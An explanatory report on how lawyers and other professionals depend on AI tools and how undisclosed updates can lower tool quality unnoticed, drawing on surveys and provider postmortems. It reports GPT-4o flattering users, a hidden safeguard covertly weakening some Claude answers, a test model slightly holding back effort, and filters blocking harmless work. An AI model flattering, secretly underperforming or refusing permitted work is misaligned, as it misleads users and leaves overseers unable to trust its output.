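# Professional reliance on AI tools and undetected drops in their quality, with law as the main case

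## How far professionals depend on AI tools, and what a drop in quality means

Lawyers, accountants, doctors and other professionals now use generative AI tools, which write text in response to written requests, for much of their research, drafting and review. The companies that make these tools keep changing them, and a change can make a tool worse at a task it used to do well. If nobody notices, the extra errors end up in contracts, court filings, tax returns and patient notes signed by professionals who trusted the tool because of its past performance. The harm depends partly on how heavily professionals rely on the tools and partly on whether anyone can detect the change.

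### How many professionals use AI, and for what

In surveys published in 2026, the share of lawyers who use AI ranges from 62% to 94%. Two of these surveys come from companies that sell software to lawyers. LexisNexis published *Scaling up* (2026), and the practice-software firm 8am ran a survey covered in LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). The legal publishers Law360 and Bloomberg Law polled lawyers for *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) and *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). The State Bar of Texas (2026) surveyed attorneys in its state. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports on a study of recent graduates by NALP, a US association for legal careers, and its research foundation.

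| Source | Who answered | Any use | Frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals, mid-2026 | 94% | 74% weekly, 34% daily |
| LawSites, on 8am | Over 1,300 legal professionals, autumn 2025 | 81% | 59% several times a week or daily |
| Bloomberg Law | Over 700 lawyers | 83% | not given |
| Law360 | 395 US law firm lawyers, November 2025 to January 2026 | not given | 70% weekly |
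| So, on NALP | 1,302 US law graduates of 2022, November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% | 48% "frequently" or "occasionally" |
| State Bar of Texas | Texas attorneys, 2026 | 62% | not given |

The NALP figure could be 78% or 48%, depending on whether "use" includes the 30% of graduates who use AI rarely. The levels in the table are therefore rough. The upward trend is much more certain, because each pollster can compare its own results over time. The Texas figure rose from 30% in 2024 to 62%. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) gives LexisNexis figures of 11% in 2023, 41% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Some of the latest increase may be due to wording, because *Over 60% of UK lawyers now ‘use GenAI’* (Legal IT Insider) gives the 2025 figure for generative AI, while the 2026 report also refers to "AI tools" in general.

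Legal research is the most common use of AI in most of these surveys. In the LexisNexis survey, 69% of lawyers use AI for research, 62% for summarising documents, and 53% each for drafting and for document review. Among in-house lawyers, 89% use AI at least weekly, compared with 52% of barristers. The ranking is similar in Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), where 80% of the legal professionals who use generative AI use it for research and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. Thomson Reuters also sells legal AI. It drew its 1,514 respondents from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with the technology.

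Tax and accounting look much the same, and again most of the figures come from vendors. Karbon, which makes software for accounting firms, says 98% of accounting professionals use AI and 74% use it daily, according to CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026). Insightful Accountant's *Thomson Reuters study finds Governance needs to catch up to AI-adoption* gives a lower figure for daily use, 57.2% of tax and audit professionals. A survey about tax research alone is more useful. Blue J, which sells AI tax research, and CPA.com surveyed more than 1,000 US tax professionals and found that 60% used AI for tax research at least weekly, up from 33% in 2025 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Blue J and CPA.com Survey Finds AI Adoption Among Tax Firms*).

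The best source on doctors is the American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% said they use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. This figure includes any use at all, so it is comparable to the 94% for UK lawyers rather than to the figures for daily use.

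### Use and dependence

A person depends on a tool when, without it, they could no longer do the work in the time available or judge whether the result is right. Someone can use a tool every day without depending on it. An experienced litigator whose caseload has doubled may depend on the tool for speed alone. A trainee in an unfamiliar field may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, even with plenty of time.

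Only LexisNexis gives a figure for dependence across a broad group of lawyers. One in ten of its UK respondents said they were "dependent on AI to do their jobs". The share was 15% in large law firms, 13% in in-house teams, 9% in small firms and 6% at the Bar. LexisNexis does not give the wording of the question, so respondents may have meant different things by "dependent". It also does not say how many of the 543 respondents work in large firms. If about 100 do, sampling error alone means the true figure for large firms could be anywhere between 8% and 22%. The results suggest only that a minority of lawyers already consider themselves dependent on AI, and that the share is probably higher in big commercial practices.

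Claims that nearly all professionals depend on AI rest on weaker evidence. *87% of in-house teams couldn’t work without AI* (Robbie, 2026) reports that 87% of in-house legal leaders call AI "essential" to their daily work. The analyst behind that figure interviewed only 30 people, all from organisations that are customers of the legal AI company Legora, so 87% means 26 people. Calling AI "essential" is also a weaker claim than the headline's claim that teams couldn't work without it.

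Professionals may still depend on AI more than their own descriptions suggest. Law Gazette (2026) reports a survey of more than 500 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland by Clio, another software vendor, in which 78% of active AI users said they could handle a higher volume of work. Once a firm has set its staffing and fixed fees by that volume, going back to manual work means turning clients away or missing deadlines, however its lawyers describe their own reliance. An inability to judge AI output is even harder to report, because the person affected may not know about it. One Australian paralegal told Thomson Reuters that they often doubted their own reading of case law and found AI "very useful to confirm my understanding". If that tool got worse, so would the paralegal's check on their own work.

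However, much AI use is shallow. Jen Leonard, a consultant whom Law360 interviewed, describes most of it as "surface level", such as summarising documents or polishing emails. A lawyer who lost those functions would be little more than annoyed. Whether long-term use also weakens skill is a separate and disputed question. Among the lawyers LexisNexis surveyed, 52% worry about becoming too reliant on AI, five times the share who say they already depend on it.

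### From model maker to client

A legal AI product usually involves four parties. A model maker, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains a *model*, the system that turns input text into output text. A vendor, such as Harvey, Legora or Thomson Reuters (which makes the CoCounsel assistant), builds a legal product around one or more models. A law firm licenses the product, and the firm's client receives the advice.

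Suppose an associate asks such a product whether a tenant can end a lease early. The vendor's *harness*, meaning the software and settings around the model, adds standing instructions to the question, determines how much of the earlier conversation to keep, and sets how much effort the model spends on the answer. The product then fetches court decisions, statutes or the firm's own documents for the model to use, a step called *retrieval*. The model writes an answer from those documents and from patterns it learned in training. The associate edits the answer, a partner may read it, and it goes to the client. A fault at any of these steps can leave the associate with the same kind of result, a confidently worded paragraph with citations. For example, if retrieval misses an appeal decision that changed the law last month, even a model that is working properly will state the old law.

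A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. An *alias* is a stable name that may point to different snapshots over time. When a vendor's software calls a model by its alias, the model maker can point the alias at a new snapshot, which changes the product without the vendor or the firm changing anything. A vendor can avoid this by requesting a particular snapshot until the model maker retires that snapshot, but the vendor may still change the harness or the retrieval. A *silent update* is any change to a deployed system that affects what users get and that nobody discloses with a named version and date.

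Most large law firms are using or exploring several AI products at once. The International Legal Technology Association asked more than 500 law firms which products they were using or exploring. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports the shares as 76% for Microsoft 365 Copilot, 44% each for CoCounsel and Anthropic's Claude, and 43% for Harvey. Among firms with 700 or more lawyers, the shares for Copilot, Harvey, Claude, Legora and CoCounsel add up to 326%, so the average firm of that size was using or exploring more than three of the five. Claude comes directly from the company that makes the model, without a separate vendor in between. *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that some firms build their own tools, and that many that buy from vendors sign for only one year at a time. A one-year contract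 makes it easier to leave a vendor whose product has declined, but frequent switching leaves a firm with a shorter record of how any one product behaves.

In another Thomson Reuters survey, of 1,816 professionals in March and April 2026, 34% said they use AI tools that their organisation has not approved, according to LawSites (2026). A firm cannot monitor the quality of a tool it does not know about. Professionals also use general chatbots for more serious work than vendors of specialised tools sometimes suggest. LexisNexis' *Integrating AI into legal workflows* places these chatbots mainly in lower-risk tasks such as internal drafting and marketing. But among Texas attorneys who use AI, ChatGPT is the most common tool (63%) and legal research is the most common use (53%), so at least 16% both use ChatGPT and use AI for legal research.

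### A steady error rate and a rate that has moved

Every tool in these chains makes mistakes, at rates that vary widely with the task. Two kinds of mistake matter especially in law. A *fabricated citation* refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, and looking it up reveals the error. A *misgrounded citation* refers to a real source that does not support the statement it is cited for, so someone has to read the source to find the error.

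A firm can manage a known error rate if the rate stays constant. It can keep the tool away from tasks where errors would do too much harm, and set the amount of review to suit the rest. The error rate that a firm measures when it accepts a tool is its *baseline*. *Quality degradation* is a rise, lasting or temporary, in how often or how badly the tool's output is wrong or incomplete, compared with an earlier period. The definition includes severity because a change that replaced every fabricated citation with a misgrounded one would make each error harder to find without changing the number of errors.

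A change in an AI tool's error rate can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose one firm knows that its tool makes a serious error in 10% of answers, and its review catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of answers reach clients with an error. A second firm has a better tool, wrong in 3% of answers, so it reviews more lightly and catches half the errors, and 1.5% of answers reach clients with an error. Then the second tool's error rate rises to 6%. It is still more accurate than the first firm's tool, but with unchanged review, 3% of the second firm's answers now reach clients with an error. The second firm's review was reasonable for the error rate it had measured, but nobody told it that the rate had changed.

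An overall rate can also hide a decline on one kind of task. A new model may do better on most tasks but worse on the one a firm's property lawyers use it for all day, and the vendor could still announce an improvement in good faith.

### Why a move goes unnoticed

Careless reasoning in a junior lawyer's memo often comes with careless writing, so supervisors learn to treat careless writing as a warning sign. They can't rely on that sign with AI output, because a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. In the LexisNexis report, Bhavisa Patel of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland warned against treating AI output as reliable "simply because it looks polished".

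Chance can also hide a change in quality. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one bad answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. Suppose a lawyer gets 20 answers a week from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, that the errors fall at random, and that the lawyer spots every one, which is unusual. The lawyer will see two or more errors in about 26% of weeks. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the lawyer will still see no more than one error in about 39% of weeks, so one week's errors can't reliably show which rate applies. Across 1,000 answers, the expected number of errors rises from 50 to 100, a difference far too large for chance to explain. A firm could therefore detect a drop in quality that none of its lawyers could detect alone, if somebody collected the errors in one place.

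Few organisations seem to be set up for that. Only 18% of the professionals in Thomson Reuters' survey said their organisation measures the return on its AI tools, and another 40% did not know. Thomson Reuters lists cost savings, staff usage, staff and client satisfaction, projected revenue and new business as measures of return, but not error rates. A tool could therefore get steadily worse while usage and savings went up. Also in the LexisNexis report, Peter Lee of the law firm Simmons & Simmons recommends regularly monitoring how AI systems perform.

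Without such monitoring, a firm discovers its mistakes only when events expose them, which can take years in legal work. An opponent may catch a false citation within days of a filing, but a badly drafted indemnity clause does no visible harm until the parties have a dispute, and most never do. By the time a dispute reveals the error, the tool may have changed several times, and the firm may have used it for hundreds of other contracts.

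Clients are poorly placed to report a problem earlier. They pay a lawyer because they cannot judge the law themselves, and many do not know that AI was used. In Clio's survey, 81% of firms said they disclose their use of AI at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients recalled being told. Both figures could be accurate, since the 81% includes firms that disclose only occasionally. In Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026), four in ten law firm respondents said their firm does not disclose AI use on bills at all. A client who finds an odd clause in a contract will most likely blame the lawyer or the law, and so has no reason to report a fault in a tool.

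## How a tool can get worse without its users being told

Several companies can change a legal AI product, and each can change it in more than one place. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups these places into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people reach it. The paper covers nine model makers and seven companies that host models, using only what an outsider can see, such as documentation and responses to ordinary requests. Most of the declines that Anthropic and OpenAI have explained in public since 2025 began outside the model.

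### Where a change can enter

*Model-layer* changes alter the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn input into output. A model maker may train the model further, train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run (quantization). Quantization is easy to overlook because the model keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall found that the host Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

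Larger changes can happen under the same alias. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A vendor could have followed the changes in DeepSeek's release notes, but a lawyer using the vendor's product probably would not have known about them.

*System-layer* changes affect the harness, retrieval, the classifiers that screen requests, and *routing* (the rules that decide which model or server handles a request). Retrieval depends on an index, the searchable copy of the cases and statutes the product can fetch. If a vendor rebuilds the index and a batch of recent decisions fails to load, the product can't fetch them, but every citation in its answers may still be genuine. A lawyer may therefore find this the hardest of these faults to notice.

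*Surface-layer* differences arise between a chat product and the *API*, the programming interface through which a vendor's software sends requests to a model. Seven of the nine model makers offer both, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot runs its chatbot at a given time. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API lacks. A lawyer who suspects the firm's research tool has gotten worse and tries the same question in ChatGPT is therefore comparing two systems that may differ in several ways.

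Faults in the chips and low-level software that run a model can also change its answers, though Abraham and Bucknall do not list these components. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Where the change happens | Example | Possible effect on a legal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An alias moves to a new snapshot | Drafting improves but citations get less reliable |
| Harness | The vendor tells the model to keep answers short | The answer leaves out an exception to the rule |
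| Retrieval index | New decisions fail to load | The answer states last year's law |
| Routing | Hard questions go to a quicker, weaker model | The answer misses the second step of a two-step test |
| Serving hardware and software | A fault makes the model choose an unlikely word | One date or figure is wrong in an otherwise sound clause |
| Chat product or API | The two run different snapshots | A check in the chat product gives false comfort |

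### Three faults at once: August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers during the same few weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that accepts much longer inputs. Those servers gave worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

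The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on August 25 on servers with Google's chips. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and picking one of the more likely tokens. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious errors.

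The third fault was harder to pin down. At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, which exposed an old fault in the software that translates programs into instructions for Google's chips. The system's fast, approximate method for finding the most likely token sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem, but Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same request could work once and fail the next time, depending on unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on.

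Stray Thai characters in a contract would prompt someone to look again, but an answer from the wrong server would show no such sign. Neither would a clause in which the third fault had replaced the most likely word with a plausible but wrong one.

The first fault also affected users unevenly. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the episode. Firms that used Claude through other companies were much less affected. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the share of misrouted requests stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The second and third faults did not reach either service.

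Averages hide a fault like this. Suppose a tool is normally wrong in 5% of answers and every misrouted request produces a wrong answer, which is much worse than anything Anthropic described. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise only to about 5.8%. A test across all traffic could easily miss that increase, even if a lawyer whose requests kept going to the wrong server got wrong answers all afternoon. With 16% misrouted, the error rate would reach about 20%, but only while misrouting stayed at that level.

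Anthropic tested its changes with standard test sets, safety tests and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. The tests did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the test results were noisy. The company was not testing continuously on the live systems, where the routing fault arose. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they could not easily examine the bad answers.

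Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent. The pattern was still confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on its own services on September 16, six weeks after the routing fault began, and was still rolling out the correction on Bedrock when it published its explanation.

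### Three product changes: March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next episode to three changes in Claude Code's harness, with no change to the model or the API. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building similar products, and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes worked so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. The company reversed the change on April 7.

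On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to save users money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. An AI legal assistant with the same fault might review a set of leases consistently all morning, then lose track of its reasons for flagging a clause after the lawyer came back from lunch.

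On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. It limited the text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Together with other changes to the instructions, it made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, writes that Anthropic rolled out the Claude Code changes "quietly". That word does not quite fit the first change, since Anthropic explained the new effort level in a message inside the product. Users knew about the setting but could not know how much it would affect their work, and Anthropic expected a small effect based on its tests.

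The tests missed the other two changes for different reasons. The March 26 bug got through several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic had tested the April 16 instruction for several weeks and had seen no decline, but those tests did not measure what the instruction damaged. During the investigation, it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop.

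Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems. Users again supplied the key evidence, and Anthropic credits those who sent in reports or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

Many of those users were programmers, who often learn of a fault within minutes because their code does not run. Lawyers rarely find out so quickly. They may benefit from programmers' complaints when the fault is in a model or server that both groups use. But programmers will never come across a fault in a legal vendor's own index of case law, so only the vendor and its legal customers can report it.

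### Comparable episodes at OpenAI

OpenAI has had similar problems, including one clear case in the model layer. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as too agreeable, saying that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

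The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage of its review and released the update. It had expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

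In legal work, such a fault would be unusually hard to notice. A lawyer who asks whether an argument is sound may be pleased to hear that it is and rate the answer highly, so user ratings could go up as the advice got worse.

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 went wrong in the system layer. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a group of models behind a router, which switches to slower, deeper reasoning when a question needs it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router was out of action for "a chunk of the day" on launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). The product was still called GPT-5, so users could not tell from the name that the router had stopped working. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering (quoted in Willison, 2025).

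Six months later OpenAI was deliberately switching models in Codex, its programming assistant. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that requests that look like possible hacking may go to an older model, GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote that page, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line program notified users of the switch, and the company promised the notice for its other versions within days. One paying user had already discovered the switch alone. *Ask HN* (2026), the user's post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes how Codex suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon in February 2026. The user turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 named in the response, although the request had been for GPT-5.3-Codex.

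*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide, reports that by the end of April the switch was visible in both the product and the response data. It also describes dozens of complaints that the filter had caught harmless programming work. Abraham and Bucknall write that no provider in their sample discloses in the API response how it routes a request. Codex is a partial exception, though users still have to trust OpenAI that the model name in the response is correct.

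On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), covering three parts of its API. The first notice gave no cause and described no symptoms. On status pages, "degraded performance" can mean slow or failed responses as well as worse answers, so a law firm reading the notice could not have told whether it needed to recheck any work.

### A deliberate reduction: Claude Fable 5

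In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened a model for one kind of work. It released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, on June 9. The announcement listed three sensitive subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its output. Anthropic said it would send requests on these subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user each time.

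The *system card*, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities, described a fourth restriction that the announcement had left out. It covered work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording, including the statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the text the model receives, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it works, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

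Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid helping other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's separate explanation for keeping the restriction invisible. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, catch fewer harmless requests by mistake and be ready sooner.

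*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds an argument in Anthropic's favour. Attackers often defeat a filter by trying many versions of a request to see which get through. If a blocked request still produces a reasonable but weaker answer, they cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded.

Critics worried that honest researchers would also be unable to detect the filter, and so could not report its mistakes. Earlier filters had often caught harmless requests, and users' complaints had helped Anthropic to correct them. An invisible filter would draw no such complaints, and Anthropic could widen the restriction without outsiders noticing. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* asks why Anthropic did not simply send the affected requests to a weaker model openly, as it did for cybersecurity and biology. Goldman reports that AI safety experts who usually side with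 Anthropic joined the criticism, as did some of its former employees.

Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy within a day. It kept the restriction, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, says that such requests are now either visibly sent to an Opus model or refused with a reason. Anthropic warned that the visible filter might block more harmless requests at first.

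Anthropic's case shows that a provider can lower the quality of its answers to one category of request alone, without any sign that the user could see. A firm that tested only its most common tasks would not detect a restriction on a rare one. The method can also have side effects. Anthropic reports that the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in early prototypes, and says it dealt with them before launch. Anthropic did not target legal work, and none of these accounts suggests that any provider has deliberately weakened legal answers.

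The episode also weakens general assurances from providers. In its April account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic had written "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it launched a model with a safeguard designed to make some answers less useful. Anthropic may have meant the April statement to cover only cost-cutting or hidden changes to existing models, but a customer could reasonably have read it more broadly. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard with a named version and date, so it was not strictly a silent update, but users could not find out whether it had affected a particular answer.

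Even when Anthropic discloses a switch to another model, the lawyer may not learn of it. Anthropic's own apps show the user a notice. Through the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and tells the vendor's software why. The vendor can then have another model answer, and it decides whether its product tells the lawyer. A lawyer working on a data breach or a biotechnology patent could plausibly set off one of these filters. The substitute, Opus 4.8, is weaker at legal work too, scoring 10.4 to Fable 5's 13.3 on a set of legal tasks that the vendor Harvey keeps private. The difference may still be hard to notice. In the discussion below *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a research paper. The reader found the work good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

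A model may also hold back effort without being told to. Anthropic saw a slight tendency to do this in a test version of the same model on a few sensitive biology tasks.

### When complaints are wrong

Willison (2025) observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that users' complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about an exception, a fault that affected some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

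Chance alone will produce many sincere complaints that a tool has got worse. Suppose 10,000 lawyers each get 20 answers a week from a tool whose error rate stays at 5%. Each week, about 160 of them will see four or more wrong answers, at least four times the average, although the tool hasn't changed. If a few of them compare notes online, they will seem to confirm one another's suspicions.

A tool's results can also get worse because people change how they use it. In autumn 2025 a growing number of programmers complained that Codex had declined, and OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. The users' experience was real, but the team believed it came partly from how they were using Codex. Their setups had become more complicated, and a growing share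 of sessions relied on summaries, which Codex uses to replace a conversation that gets too long for the model. Its results get worse with each summary in a session.

The investigation also found several real faults. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI took it out of service. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer Fitch, the team missed another fault, which shipped on October 1, 2025 and was still there after OpenAI published its findings. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the release. The fault removed some settings from the programs that Codex started on a user's computer. Fitch says it produced no obvious error message and appeared only on certain setups. It seems to have slowed Codex down more than it made its answers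 wrong, so it probably explains few of the complaints about quality.

Nobody knows what share of complaints is justified. Companies have more reason to publish an investigation when they find a fault than when they find nothing, so the published cases make real declines look more common than they are. But even a determined investigation can miss something, as OpenAI's search did. A lawyer's impression that a tool has got worse becomes much stronger evidence when several colleagues independently save examples of the same kind of error, and stronger still if the error recurs when someone repeats the request. A lack of complaints proves little, since the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it.

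## What AI tools get wrong in legal work, and which errors show

Users can complain only about errors they notice. Looking up a citation immediately exposes some errors in legal work, but experienced lawyers miss others even when they read every word. Whether anyone notices a drop in quality therefore depends partly on which kind of error has become more common.

### Kinds of error and how visible they are

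Fabricated citations are the best-known error and the easiest to catch. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a Nevada filing that cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". The name looks ordinary, but a search for it finds nothing. Partial fabrications are a little harder to catch. US lawyers cite a case by its name and its location in a published series of reports, and a model can give a real location with the wrong case name. In one example, the reference given for a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas leads to Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. Software that checks only whether the reference leads to a case would accept the citation.

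An altered quotation changes or invents the words of a real source. In a federal case in Colorado, a plaintiff attributed a quotation about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to the US Supreme Court's decision in Chambers v. NASCO. The decision deals with that power but doesn't contain the quoted words. Someone who remembers what the case was about might therefore find the quotation convincing, and only a comparison with the original text exposes it. Even a one-word change, such as replacing "must" with "may", can change what a rule requires.

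Misgrounded citations, in which a real source does not support the claim, take longer to catch. A defendant's lawyer in Pennsylvania cited Blackwell v. Eskin as requiring people who sue for defamation to show exactly what was said and where it came from. The case is real but does not address that point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker involve such citations. The tracker can list only errors that somebody caught, so the true share is probably higher.

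A lawyer can read a cited source carefully and still miss that the law is outdated, because the source may say exactly what the tool claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) shows LexisNexis' research tool applying the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who opened the 1992 decision that adopted the test would find it there, but would also have to check later decisions to learn that it had been overruled.

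An AI tool can cite a real, current rule that applies to a different state or kind of dispute. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The tool says yes and cites a real federal rule with a 30-day deadline, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake only makes the client hurry. The reverse mistake, giving a client in a private dispute 60 days instead of 30, could make them miss the deadline and lose the appeal.

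When an AI tool leaves something out, the reader has nothing on the page to question. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI asked several legal tools to extract all the text about disclaimers of warranties from a document. Law firms had identified three such clauses. Every tool found at least one, but none found all three. In legal research, a tool can similarly miss the one appeal decision that goes against the client.

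A misread fact in a long record is about as hard to spot. Suppose a tool summarises 600 pages of testimony and dates a warning email May 30 instead of May 3. If the accident happened on May 15, the summary wrongly suggests that the company did not know about the danger in time. The date doesn't look like an error, and the lawyer may not check it, having asked for a summary to avoid reading all 600 pages.

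Some errors start with a false assumption in the lawyer's question. Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the assumption and added more false information. Lawyers have little reason to doubt an answer that agrees with what they already believe.

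| Error | What exposes it | What a rise would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Looking up the case | More failed searches, and soon complaints from opponents and judges |
| Altered quotation | Comparing it with the original | No sign unless someone routinely compares quotations |
| Misgrounded citation | Reading the source | Citations still lead to real cases, but reviewers who read them reject more |
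| Outdated law | Checking the source's later history | More errors in fields where the law has just changed |
| Wrong jurisdiction or rule | Comparing the rule with the client's facts | More errors in unusual or multi-state matters |
| Omitted authority or clause | Repeating the search another way | Perhaps fewer sources per answer, often no sign at all |
| Misread fact | Going back to the record | Corrections from clients, witnesses or opponents, possibly months later |

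A firm that counts only fabricated citations could record an improvement while its tool got worse. Taranukhin and Shwartz see the same weakness in common tests of legal AI, many of which check whether a source exists and is on topic. The 30-day rule in their example would pass both checks.

### How the tools compare with lawyers

In 2024 Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to three commercial legal research tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although some vendors had advertised their citations as free of hallucinations. LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The researchers chose questions that would reveal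 weaknesses, so the tools might have done better in everyday work. The figures are now out of date because the models behind such products have changed several times.

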